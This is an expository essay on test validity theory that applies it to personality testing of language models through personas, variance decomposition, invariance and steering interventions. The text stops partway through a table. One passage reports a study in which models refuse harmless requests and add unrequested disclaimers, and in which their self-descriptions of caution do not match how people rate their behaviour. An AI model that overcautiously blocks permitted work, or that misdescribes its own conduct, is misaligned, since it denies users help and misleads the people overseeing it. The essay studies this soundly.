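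*Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (Cizek, 2016) recounts a case from the psychologist Robert Guion that falls on the measurement side. Men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line while observers judged their speed. They worked so close to the line that the men, whose arms were longer on average, were too cramped to move quickly, and more of the men failed. Suppose a man and a woman can each pack 30 cartons an hour at a comfortable distance. At the test distance, she still packs 30 but he packs only 24. If the employer requires 28, he loses the job because of where he had to sit. Such lost jobs are evidence against interpreting the scores as packing speed, because they led investigators to a source of construct-irrelevant variance, the cramped seating.

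A presentation from NAGB, the board that governs the American national school assessment, gives a hypothetical example for the other side. Doctors widely adopt a very accurate new test for a type of cancer, and many people who test positive kill themselves. Nothing irrelevant has raised these people's scores, and the test has not left out part of the disease, so by Messick's rule the suicides don't make the result a less valid sign of cancer. They do matter to whether and how doctors should use the test, and Messick would compare its benefits and risks with those of alternatives, perhaps including giving results only with counselling. The presentation concludes that consequences have no part in validity, but the cancer case alone cannot support this, because in the golf-ball case the consequences revealed an error in what people took the scores to mean.

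Good consequences do not make an interpretation valid either. Some employers have adjusted the scores of minority applicants to make hiring fairer. Messick takes no position in the passage on whether they should, but he says that the adjustments distort the scores' original meaning and that psychologists should distinguish such adjustments from valid measurement of the construct.

He also warned against treating "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, but the term is still attributed to him. *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in a journal of psychological assessment, presents it as his and defines it by quoting his description of the consequential aspect.

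### Experiments and response processes

Messick observed that, in validating tests, researchers had concentrated on how items correlate with one another and how tests correlate with other measures. He thought studies of how scores change over time, differ between groups or respond to experimental treatments were "probably even more illuminating". For example, scores on a knowledge test should rise after people are taught the subject, and scores for achievement motivation should rise when people have more to gain or lose.

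Messick ranked direct study of the processes behind the answers higher still, as "possibly most illuminating of all". The simplest method is to ask people to think aloud as they answer. Researchers can also record eye movements, time each part of a task, or build a mathematical or computer model of the steps and compare its predictions with people's answers. This is close to what Borsboom asks for with the balance-scale task. Shepard rejects Borsboom's definition of validity but agrees with him that a test needs a strong theory of how people respond.

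An experiment has to show more than a change in scores. Shepard considers the criticism that coaching undermines the SAT, an American college admissions test. Researchers could coach a randomly chosen half of a group of students and compare the two halves. If the coached students score higher, they may have become better at reading and mathematics, or they may have learned tricks that work only on the test. Shepard therefore also asks whether the gains make scores better or worse at predicting how students later perform in college.

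Under the unified view, researchers can therefore also use results from steering or fine-tuning a language model as evidence, as long as they ask what besides the construct could have changed the score. The view does not require such results, because it requires no single form of evidence. Borsboom makes the attribute's effect on the scores part of the definition of validity, whereas Messick treats an experiment that demonstrates such an effect as strong evidence for an interpretation, to be weighed with the other evidence.

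### Kane's arguments and the professional standards

So much evidence is potentially relevant that researchers may not know where to begin. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing which kinds to collect. This encouraged test makers to collect whatever was most convenient.

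Michael Kane's solution was to write out the interpretive argument first, meaning all the inferences and assumptions that lead from test scores to a conclusion or decision. The validity argument then evaluates whether the interpretive argument is plausible, and researchers concentrate on its most doubtful parts. His main example is an algebra test that colleges use to place students in either calculus or remedial algebra. As Shepard relates it, the argument for this use makes seven assumptions:

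1. The calculus course makes extensive use of certain algebra skills.
2. The content of the test matches those skills.
3. Scores generalize across samples of items and occasions.
4. No systematic error biases the scores as measures of algebra skill.
5. An appropriate measure of success in calculus is available.
6. The remedial course teaches the skills effectively.
7. Students who are already good at algebra would gain little from the remedial course.

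The sixth and seventh assumptions are about the remedial course. If the course teaches nothing, students will gain nothing from the placement even if the test measures algebra perfectly. If strong students would gain as much from the course as weak ones, there is no reason to separate them. Messick liked the approach but noted that none of the assumptions justifies adding the answers into one total, which lets strength in one skill hide weakness in another. He thought his six aspects were useful for checking whether an argument had missed something.

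Kane's later versions distinguish four inferences, which the language-testing researcher 熊澤 (Kumazawa) lists as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Suppose an employer hires people for their agreeableness. The scoring inference goes from an applicant's answers to a total of, say, 104. Generalization goes from that total to what the applicant would score with similar items on other days. Extrapolation goes from that expected score to how agreeable the applicant is outside the test, and the decision is whether to hire them. Each inference can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

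Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, adds that more ambitious claims need more support. An employer who claims only that applicants describe themselves as agreeable has less to prove than one who claims that agreeableness is a lasting trait of theirs. Kane also writes that bad consequences can make a use of test scores unacceptable, but rejecting the use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation behind it, and support for the interpretation does not validate the use.

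The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations for education, psychology and measurement publish jointly, adopted the argument approach in 1999. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores for proposed uses. It lists five sources of evidence, which for the agreeableness questionnaire might look like this:

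| Source of evidence | Example for people |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the 24 items cover the important parts of agreeableness |
| Response processes | What people think about when they answer "Insult people" |
| Internal structure | Whether answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate as they should |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores agree with acquaintances' ratings |
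| Consequences of testing | What happens to applicants and employers when scores decide who is hired |

### The case for keeping consequences out

Gregory Cizek, a measurement specialist, accepts much of the unified view, including its claims that validity concerns interpretations and comes in degrees, and that validation involves value judgments. But he thinks the definitions of Messick and the *Standards* are fatally flawed because they combine the question of what scores mean with the question of whether to use them for a given purpose.

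Cizek gives the example of a biology test at the end of a high school course. If experts find that the test matches the curriculum, this supports the claim that it measures knowledge of biology, but does not settle whether schools should withhold diplomas from students who fail. If the diploma requirement leads more students to drop out, this may be a good reason to abandon the requirement, but does not show that the test matches the curriculum less well. Cizek argues that no one can combine these two kinds of evidence into a single judgment, because neither can make up for a lack of the other, and he says that no one ever has.

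William Mehrens made a similar point in 1997, using the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Whether a man's high reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what follows from his treatment. The same year, James Popham called consequential validity the "right concern" but the "wrong concept" in the title of an article. In 2007, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen suggested new terminology that would also separate consequences from validity. Borsboom's definition leaves consequences out too.

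Consequences can be important under any of these positions. Cizek wants test users to justify each use of a test by examining its consequences, costs, fairness and alternatives, using methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether social and educational programmes work. He considers this justification as important as validation. He also accepts that consequences occasionally reveal a mistake about what a test measures, as in the golf-ball case. On that point, he and Messick are closer than their definitions of validity suggest.

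### Shepard's replies

Shepard's first reply is about what people outside the profession take "valid" to mean. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to job performance. The court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Psychologists have taught judges, parents and officials to ask whether tests are valid, so Shepard considers it a bait-and-switch to answer "yes" when the answer covers only what the scores mean. This is a good reason for testers to be careful in public, but it does not show that the two questions are the same, and Cizek could respond by always reporting both answers.

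In her second reply, Shepard argues that researchers can't collect evidence about what scores mean without knowing how they will be used. Cizek lists the match between test and curriculum as evidence about meaning, but the researcher has to decide which curriculum. If a state has just changed its standards, a test of schools' progress should match the new ones, whereas a test for diplomas should match the old ones that the students actually studied. In Cizek's own example of a college admissions test, he describes the construct as preparation for success in college, so if high scorers still need a remedial writing course, this is evidence against both the interpretation and the use. Shepard doesn't treat the price of a test as part of its validity, but she does consider it a validity problem if pupils get low scores because they are unfamiliar with the computer.

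She answers the complaint that nobody has produced an integrated judgment by saying that Cizek is looking for it in a single publication, when it takes a programme of research. Her examples include the National Research Council's work on IQ tests in special education. She admits that complete syntheses are rare.

Her argument against Borsboom is weaker. She says his definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores, and suggests we would doubt an intelligence test whose scores also depended on practice with similar questions. But Borsboom accepts that scores have other causes, so he would call such a test valid but biased. Her example better supports the complaint that calling a test "valid" in his sense gives test users too little information.

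The *On Consequential Validity* editorial tries to avoid the dispute by redefining the test. In its hypothetical example, a consultant selects personality and ability tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the hiring decisions turn out to be much worse than the correlations implied, because managers have ignored or misread the score reports. If the reports and the managers' training are part of the test, the developer is responsible for fixing them. The proposal gives developers a useful task, but it replaces a disagreement about what "validity" means with one about what "test" means.

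Cizek and Shepard differ most clearly over a test whose scores mean what they should but whose use does no good. Suppose the Gesell test measured maturity perfectly, but waiting a year still did not help immature children. Cizek would say the scores are valid but the use is unjustified, while Shepard would say the test is not valid for deciding who should wait. Both would tell schools to stop using it for that purpose, but the choice of words may affect whether anyone looks for evidence that waiting helps. Studies of children who waited a year existed when Shepard wrote in 1993, but she reports that people treated them as research on school programmes, irrelevant to the test's validity.

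## What in a language model could a psychological test measure?

To apply the causal-realist definition to the agreeableness questionnaire, we first need to know whose agreeableness it is meant to measure. With people, this is obviously whoever fills in the form. But a language model's answers depend on its weights, on the assistant character that a company trained it to present, and sometimes on another character described in the prompt. Any of these could be the thing the questionnaire is meant to measure, so the claim that the attribute exists is incomplete until we specify which of them is supposed to have it.

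Whether a model can have agreeableness also depends on what agreeableness is. A model without feelings cannot have it if it includes feeling sympathy, but might have it if it is a lasting disposition to help, trust and give way.

### The weights, the assistant and the prompted persona

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which entity would be the mind if a language model had one. That is a bigger question than whether anything in a model is agreeable, but the candidate entities are much the same.

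The weights are the easiest candidate to identify. They stay fixed while people use the model, so if they have the trait, a new prompt cannot change it. Suppose a model scores 104 on the questionnaire with no special instructions and 60 when the prompt tells it to play a ruthless landlord. The 44-point difference is then error, much as it would be if a person answered while pretending to be someone else. A researcher could instead define the trait as an average over many prompts, but would have to justify the choice of prompts. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly because its behavior varies too much across contexts for any one character to describe it.

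The second candidate is the assistant, the helpful character that chat models present by default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles. In all three, the roles differed most along a direction with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. The default assistant lies towards the librarians' end, so researchers can use a model's position along this direction to check roughly whether it is still in its assistant mode. If the assistant has the trait, rewording the instructions should hardly affect the score. The landlord's score of 60 does not measure the assistant's agreeableness.

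But the assistant may persist under a role prompt. In the same research, Llama 3.3 70B took on the human roles it was given, but when asked directly, it answered that it was both a language model and an engineer. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model that researchers had pushed deeper into the character did not. They conclude that many prompted roles are shallow and leave a more stable persona in place. If the landlord is such a role, the 60 shows only that the assistant can portray a disagreeable person.

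If the prompted persona has the trait, changing the prompt changes the trait, and a valid test should detect the change. The 1,250 sets of answers that Serapio-García and colleagues collected from each model would come from many respondents. But the persona would need a disposition that also affects its behavior outside the questionnaire. A landlord who scores 60 should also be less kind when a tenant asks for more time to pay. Otherwise the model may only be restating the prompt's description as ratings.

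| What has the trait | If the instructions are reworded | If the prompt assigns a new character |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trait stays the same, and any change in score is error | The same |
| The trained assistant | The trait stays the same, and the score should too | The score describes another character, or the assistant's acting |
| The prompted persona | The trait stays the same if the character does | The trait changes, and the score should follow |

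Beckmann and Butlin prefer a fourth candidate that earlier philosophers proposed, the model as it runs in a single conversation. This would complicate Meyer and colleagues' design, which gives every item a fresh conversation. If each conversation is a separate individual, the 24 answers come from 24 individuals, and the total is not any one individual's score. The total could still be informative if all 24 share the same trait, as runs of one model under one prompt plausibly do. But the trait may change even within one long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* found that Qwen 3 32B moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis as a user kept asking it about its own experience, so a questionnaire given early in the conversation might not measure the same character as one given late.

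### What has to vary

The causal condition concerns variation, and language models vary in at least three ways. Models differ from one another, one model's answers differ across prompts, and researchers can change a model deliberately.

A standard formula separates the first two. *EigenBench* (2025), which describes a method for comparing models' values, applies it to scores from several models that each play several personas:

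Var(T) = Var[E(T | m)] + E[Var(T | m)]

T is the score and m is the model. The first term on the right is the variance of the models' averages, and the second is the variance across personas within a model, averaged over models. Suppose model A scores 100 as the assistant and 60 as the landlord, and model B scores 90 and 50. Their averages are 80 and 70, so the first term is 25. Each score lies 20 points from its model's average, so the second term is 400. Personas therefore account for 400/425, or about 94 per cent, of the variance. This may be genuine variation in agreeableness if personas have the trait, but it is error if the weights have it.

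A model's answers also vary with chance and with the wording of the questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked models each survey question with 10 random seeds, then at temperature zero with 30 different wordings, and compared how much the answers varied in each case with how much the models' average answers differed from one another. The same check would suit a personality test. If rewording the questions changes one model's score by more than the models' average scores differ, a ranking based on a single wording is unreliable.

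The effect of a persona also depends on the model. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured seven features of the language in models' output and calculated how much of the variation came from the assigned persona and how much from sampling noise. Personas accounted for about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B and about 17 per cent in MiniMax-M2-Her, so prompting a model with many different biographies does not guarantee equally many distinct respondents.

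There is good evidence that models differ in stable ways. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had 10 open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral each word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They divided each rating into five parts: an overall average, the part shared by all the models for that word, the model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, the model's own deviation for that word, and noise. The word-by-word deviations accounted for an average of 16.9 per cent of the variance. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations. So models differ in ways that go beyond response bias, and a test could in principle measure these differences. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences affect behaviour, and no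 evidence so far connects them with agreeableness.

Steering and fine-tuning create the third kind of variation. They change one model, possibly in ways in which no two existing models differ.

### Differences between people and causes inside a person

Borsboom limits the causal claim to differences between people because the usual trait models do not describe what happens inside any one person, as *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) explains. Borsboom's example is Einstein working on the number series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries some rules, realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps, but differences in intelligence may still explain why Einstein solves more of these problems than another person does.

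The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if an attribute causes anything in a population, it must do so in at least one member. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a latent variable is relative to other people. Saying that John is one standard deviation above average in intelligence means only that he ranks above 84 per cent of the population. He could drop to the average because his own intelligence declined, or because everyone else's rose by one standard deviation, in which case his answers would stay the same. So one can make a causal claim about positions without claiming anything about what happens in John's head.

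Borsboom calls this reading unsatisfying because psychologists who look for the neural basis of personality clearly have something inside the person in mind. In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman and Bellander likewise see a conflict between research that compares individuals and the common assumption that psychological kinds belong to persons. But the reading is consistent, and it means that evidence about differences between respondents does not automatically apply within one respondent.

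For language models, the converse matters more, that what changes one model's score may not explain why different models score differently. Suppose that researchers inject a vector into a model, its total test score rises from 80 to 104, and they rule out response bias. This shows that something inside the model affects its score, but not why one unmodified model scores 80 and another scores 104. Those two models might be equal in whatever the vector changes and differ only in how they use the answer scale. To show that the same property explains the difference, researchers would have to measure it in many unmodified models and find that it accounts for the differences in their scores. This is hard because each model has its own activation space, and a distance along a direction in one has no obvious equivalent in another.

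### An ontological error?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) adopt Borsboom's definition and argue that most psychological testing of language models ignores it. They compare such testing to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number cannot mean what it would mean for a person. They call treating a model's scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits an "ontological error", a mistake about what exists.

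Human-like average scores are easy to get. On one Big Five questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, people's average trait scores range from 2.89 to 3.66. A respondent that answered at random would average about 3, and so would one that gave the same answer to every item, because the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would balance out.

Their main requirement is measurement invariance, meaning that items work the same way in different groups. They apply the linear formula S = c + λA + U to one item at a time and call λ the item's loading on the trait. For scores to be comparable, people and models should have the same c and λ for each item. Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times. The item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things has a loading of .60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people, but .25 in GPT-4's answers. Squaring these loadings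 gives the share of variance in answers to the item that the trait explains, about 36 per cent for people and 6 per cent for GPT-4.

The robot comparison works only if models lack the trait being tested, and nobody knows whether they do. We know that a robot arm has no pulse because we know what a pulse is and can check that the arm has no heart. We have no comparable check for agreeableness in a model, and Sühr and colleagues grant that researchers cannot prove that models lack personality. Their argument shows that a human-like score is poor evidence for a human-like trait, which is a serious problem, but it doesn't establish that the trait is absent.

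Their own example of working memory fits this weaker conclusion. In 1974 psychologists proposed that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments before the evidence favoured two connected but separate systems. On Borsboom's definition, a test of working memory could have been valid throughout those decades, before anyone could know it. Tests of traits in language models might be in the same situation now.

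A failure of measurement invariance doesn't make a test invalid in Borsboom's sense either, because he requires only that the attribute have some effect on the scores. Standardised loadings also shrink when the attribute varies less. If the item were equally sensitive and equally noisy in both groups, the loading would fall from .60 to .25 if the variance of open-mindedness across GPT-4's runs were about an eighth of its variance across people. We should expect the variance across runs to be small, since all 100 used the same model and instructions and differed only through random sampling and the influence of earlier answers, which stayed in the conversation. GPT-4 gave the same answer to 18 of the 60 items in every run. It would be worse for the test if the component labelled open-mindedness in GPT-4's answers were something else, because the .25 would then not be evidence about open-mindedness.

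Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also note that researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or context and see whether scores change as a theory predicts, which tests the causal condition more directly than comparing loadings does.

### The search for human traits in GPT models

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) made a larger comparison, also using Borsboom's definition, in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in 2025). They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, drawing the temperature at random between 0 and 1 to produce variation. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six broad traits with ten items each. The other, the Dark Side of Humanity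 Scale, measures four traits, including sadistic cruelty, with 42 items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". The two older models could not have memorised this scale because it came out after their training data ended.

Peereboom and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Items that reflect the same trait should form a group. For people, the HEXACO items mostly formed the expected groups, though the fit to the published six-trait structure was mediocre. When the researchers tried to fit that structure to GPT-3.5's answers, they got impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the calculation found no solution. When they searched for any other structure, they found mostly arbitrary groups, and in both models the first group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Neither model's answers to the dark-trait scale were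 suitable for factor analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out the analysis.

Simple total scores would have given a different impression. All three models scored higher than people on agreeableness, and GPT-3.5 scored higher on sadistic cruelty, which might have alarmed someone who took the total at face value. Among people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with the four dark traits (−.33 to −.57). The correlations were about +.4 for GPT-3.5 but negative for GPT-4 (−.22 to −.24), which could be mistaken for evidence that the tests work on GPT-4.

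Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in models and that models may not have those traits. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Their analysis treats a model as a population and each run as a member of it. If a model is more like an individual, repeated runs resemble one person taking the test 400 times, and a stable trait would produce no variation between them. Peereboom and colleagues recognise this problem but reply that even then the dark traits should correlate negatively with honesty-humility. That doesn't follow because, as Borsboom argues, a pattern found across people need not hold within one person. GPT-4 Turbo's constant answers are also compatible with an unchanging trait.

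Their study therefore provides little evidence about differences between models. Meyer and colleagues compared models and found that the differences mostly reflected response bias, at least on the personality questionnaires they used. Human questionnaires have so far measured both kinds of variation poorly.

### Attributes of a model's own

Models may have stable attributes that tests designed for people don't measure. Sühr and colleagues suggest that human traits such as anxiety may be meaningless for models, and that models differ on some dimensions that wouldn't apply to people.

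*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this idea with 300 new items about things chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Five factors emerged: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. They were highly consistent, with alphas of at least .93, and reappeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the runs separately. They did not match the Big Five.

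Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of these on the five factors, and three language models rated them all. The human and model ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, though with only 25 models even that could be chance. The human ratings were also noisy, but Contreras estimated that they were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78.

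Guardedness is the most informative case. People and model judges agreed on which models were more guarded (.63), so models probably differ in guardedness, and the existence condition looks easier to meet than it is for agreeableness. But self-reported guardedness correlated at −.14 with the human ratings, so there is no sign that a model's caution affects its score. Contreras suggests that companies' training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. If so, the questionnaire might be a valid test of a model's tendency to describe itself as cautious, but testing caution itself would require samples of behaviour.

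## What can changing an attribute prove about a test, in people and in models?

Contreras compared 25 models without altering them, so the weak correlation between described and observed caution does not show how making one model more cautious would affect its answers. On the causal-realist view, the questionnaire's validity depends on such effects. The most direct way to test for them is to change the attribute and see whether the score changes, but researchers have to make sure that they have changed the attribute and nothing else that affects the score.

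### The conditions on an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. A barometer shows why it matters how X is changed. Low air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the readings predict storms. If someone sets the needle at random, storms no longer go with low readings. But if they check the pressure first and set the needle to match, storms still go with low readings, even though the needle has no effect on the weather.

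To apply this to a test, let X be the attribute, Y the score and the intervention a coaching programme meant to make people more agreeable. Woodward's four conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, then become:

1. The programme alone determines how agreeable the person is, overriding all earlier influences.
2. The programme does not affect the score by any route that bypasses agreeableness.
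3. Nothing that leads to the programme also affects the score by another route.
4. The programme leaves the score's other causes as they were.

Placebo effects violate the second condition, because being treated may itself help patients recover even if the drug is useless. A programme that teaches people which answers sound agreeable violates it too. Setting the needle to match the pressure violates the third condition. Comparing people who signed up for coaching with people who didn't also violates the third condition if those who signed up already liked to think of themselves as kind.

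The structural model S = c + λA + U shows what goes wrong. If the programme changes the attribute by ΔA and the other causes by ΔU, the score changes by

ΔS = λΔA + ΔU

A one-point rise in the score could mean that λ = 1 and the attribute rose by one point. It could also mean that λ = 0 and something in U rose by one point, in which case the test is invalid. Woodward's conditions rule out the second explanation by making ΔU zero.

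Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, connects this account to Borsboom's. He proposes a minimal condition, that a measure of an attribute is valid only if the attribute causes the measured outcome, and leaves others free to add requirements. Like Borsboom, he rejects correlation as a substitute for causation, and he adds that a correlation due to a common cause breaks down when the attribute changes for some other reason.

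This reasoning isn't circular, even though the definition of an intervention already mentions causes. As Woodward argues, researchers need to know how the programme affects agreeableness and the score's other causes, but they don't need to know beforehand whether agreeableness affects the score. They do need evidence that agreeableness changed, and that evidence cannot be the score they are trying to validate.

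### Why interventions on people are imprecise

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, point out that psychologists can manipulate drugs, pictures or teaching materials about as well as other scientists manipulate their variables. In a drug trial, random assignment balances the other causes of recovery across the groups, and the pill can contain the drug without other active ingredients. But to validate a test of agreeableness, psychologists need to change agreeableness, which they can do only indirectly, through instructions, conversation or other stimuli.

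Such interventions are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. Eronen and Bringmann's example is research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In some experiments, people resist eating cookies and then attempt another task that needs self-control. If they do badly, they may have used up the resource, but they may also be annoyed or have lost interest. Even the basic effect is doubtful, because a replication across many laboratories found a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations.

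Therapy and drugs can both change several traits at once, which makes it hard to tell which change altered a test score. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies, found that neuroticism fell most and extraversion also rose in patients treated for other problems, according to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*. The meta-analysis also found that the type of therapy made little difference to how much traits changed, so it is hard to tell which part of a treatment was responsible. *Personality Change*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, reports that the antidepressant fluoxetine makes many people both more extraverted and less anxious. If such a patient's extraversion score rises, the patient may have become more sociable or may feel less anxious about describing themselves as sociable.

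Mood induction and brain stimulation are no more exact. A sad film may leave viewers tired or uncooperative as well as sad. A magnetic pulse acts directly on brain tissue, but that tissue serves many functions, and the participant can usually hear and feel the pulse.

*Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) also describes psychological interventions as "soft". Coaching influences agreeableness, but family, work and temperament continue to influence it too, so coaching fails Woodward's first condition. If researchers assign people to coaching at random, and coaching affects scores only through agreeableness, a difference between the groups still shows that agreeableness affects scores. But when an intervention is both soft and fat-handed, researchers know neither how much they changed the attribute nor what else they changed.

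Vague concepts make this worse. Eronen gives the example of "impaired concentration", which patients use to describe a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. These may have different causes and effects, so an intervention on "impaired concentration" has no single target, and a change in any of the three may change scores on a questionnaire about it. Agreeableness, with facets from trust to modesty, could also combine several attributes with different causes and effects.

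Finally, nobody can reset a person and run the experiment again without the coaching. Trials compare groups instead, and a group average doesn't show how much each person changed. An average rise of half a point could mean everybody rose by half a point, or that half rose by one point and the rest did not change.

### What trials of trait change have found

Even so, there is experimental evidence that people's trait scores can change. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,523 people who wanted to change a trait. Participants used a smartphone coaching app for three months, and a control group waited a month before starting. Those who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and those who wanted to decrease one rated themselves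 0.58 lower.

The ratings by friends, relatives and partners are more useful for judging the questionnaire. They rose by 0.35 standard deviations for people who wanted to increase a trait. For people who wanted to decrease one, the ratings fell by 0.22, which was not statistically significant. The rise is hard to explain if coaching only taught participants to answer differently. But some observers may have heard about the participants' goals, and the coaching may have changed mood or confidence along with the trait.

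The average result across studies is smaller. Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research*, combined 26 effects from seven studies of people who were trying to change. Traits moved in the desired direction by an average of 0.22 standard deviations from before to after the intervention (95 per cent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.43). Some of this change might have happened anyway, since Haehner and colleagues estimate from other research that people who want to change move by about 0.14 in three months without an intervention. For agreeableness, the average was 0.15 (interval −0.23 to 0.52), so the studies do not establish that these programmes change it.

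Haehner and colleagues also list 15 categories of technique, such as goal setting, feedback and practising new behaviour. By their counts, the programme behind an effect used about eight of them on average. Such a programme could raise a score in many ways.

Using more than one kind of measure can help narrow down the explanations for a change in scores. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, gave 165 adults an eight-week course that drew on mindfulness training, counselling and social skills training. They measured emotional stability and extraversion by questionnaire and by the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to infer how closely people associate themselves with a trait. Questionnaire scores changed for both traits, but the implicit measure changed only for extraversion. The course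 may have changed how people describe their emotional stability without changing much else, or the reaction-time test may be insensitive to that trait. This analysis did not use the study's control group, so it cannot establish that the course caused any of these changes.

Experiments therefore give causal evidence about personality tests in people, but the evidence is about group averages, the changes are small, and it is usually unclear which attribute the intervention changed.

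### What models add

Woodward defines the effect of a change as the difference between two outcomes in the same circumstances, one with the change and one without. Researchers must estimate one of these outcomes in people, but they can observe both in exact copies of a language model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine a network's activations and outputs. Even if the software then draws answers at random, it draws them from the same probabilities every time.

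Researchers can also set the exact size of the change and repeat the test at many sizes. They can compare a direction with random ones of the same length, which is a closer control than any placebo in a coaching trial. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction separating English from Chinese in a small open model. Adding it in one layer made 99.4 per cent of the characters in replies to English prompts Chinese. With random vectors of the same length, the figure was 2.7 per cent, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the switch.

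All this requires access to activations. Companies offer closed models without their weights, so outside researchers cannot disable or alter internal components. For this reason, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends behavioural methods for closed models.

Applying Woodward's conditions to both cases shows where models help:

| Condition | Coaching a person | Injecting a vector into a model |
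|---|---|---|
| The intervention alone sets the attribute | No, other influences continue | No, the vector adds to whatever is already there |
| It reaches the score only through the attribute | Doubtful, because participants learn which answers count as progress | Doubtful, because the vector may change how the model uses the answer scale |
| Its own causes do not affect the score | Met on average by random assignment | Met exactly, because the researcher sets the strength |
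| The score's other causes stay the same | Doubtful, because mood and motivation may change | The weights and prompt stay the same, but other internal features may change |

Comparing exact copies of a model does not show whether the steering vector changed the score through the attribute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a steering vector may activate an unintended correlated feature, which would make injection fat-handed as well. For example, agreeable sentences are also more cheerful, more polite and more flattering to the speaker than disagreeable ones, so a vector made from the contrast may carry all of these differences.

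Successful steering also doesn't reveal which direction the model normally uses. In the simplest approximation, adding a small vector v to the activations changes the output by Jv, where J is a table of each output's sensitivity to each activation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Jw = 0 for many vectors w, so v + w changes the output exactly as v does. If the output depended only on the first of two activations, (1, 0) and (1, 5) would be equally good steering vectors, although they point in very different directions.

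Researchers must therefore decide what agreeableness in a model would be, and how to recognise it, before they can claim to have changed it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same point about prompts. Telling a model that "everyone agrees" may change its answer without involving anything like social pressure. Repeating such an experiment exactly does not help with this problem.

### An invented questionnaire

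In this invented example, a questionnaire has ten agreeableness items, five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed, each answered from 1 to 5. An unmodified model answers 3 to every item. Scores are averages, so the model scores 3 on the full scale and on any part of it.

Now a researcher injects a vector that makes the model agree one point more with every statement, so it answers 4 to all ten. The forward-keyed items are scored 4 each, but the reverse-keyed items are scored 2, so the score on the full scale stays at 3. The score on a short version with only the forward-keyed items rises to 4. If another vector raises the model's agreeableness by one point, the model answers 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones, and the scores on both versions rise to 4.

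| What the vector does | Five forward-keyed items | Five reverse-keyed items | Full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
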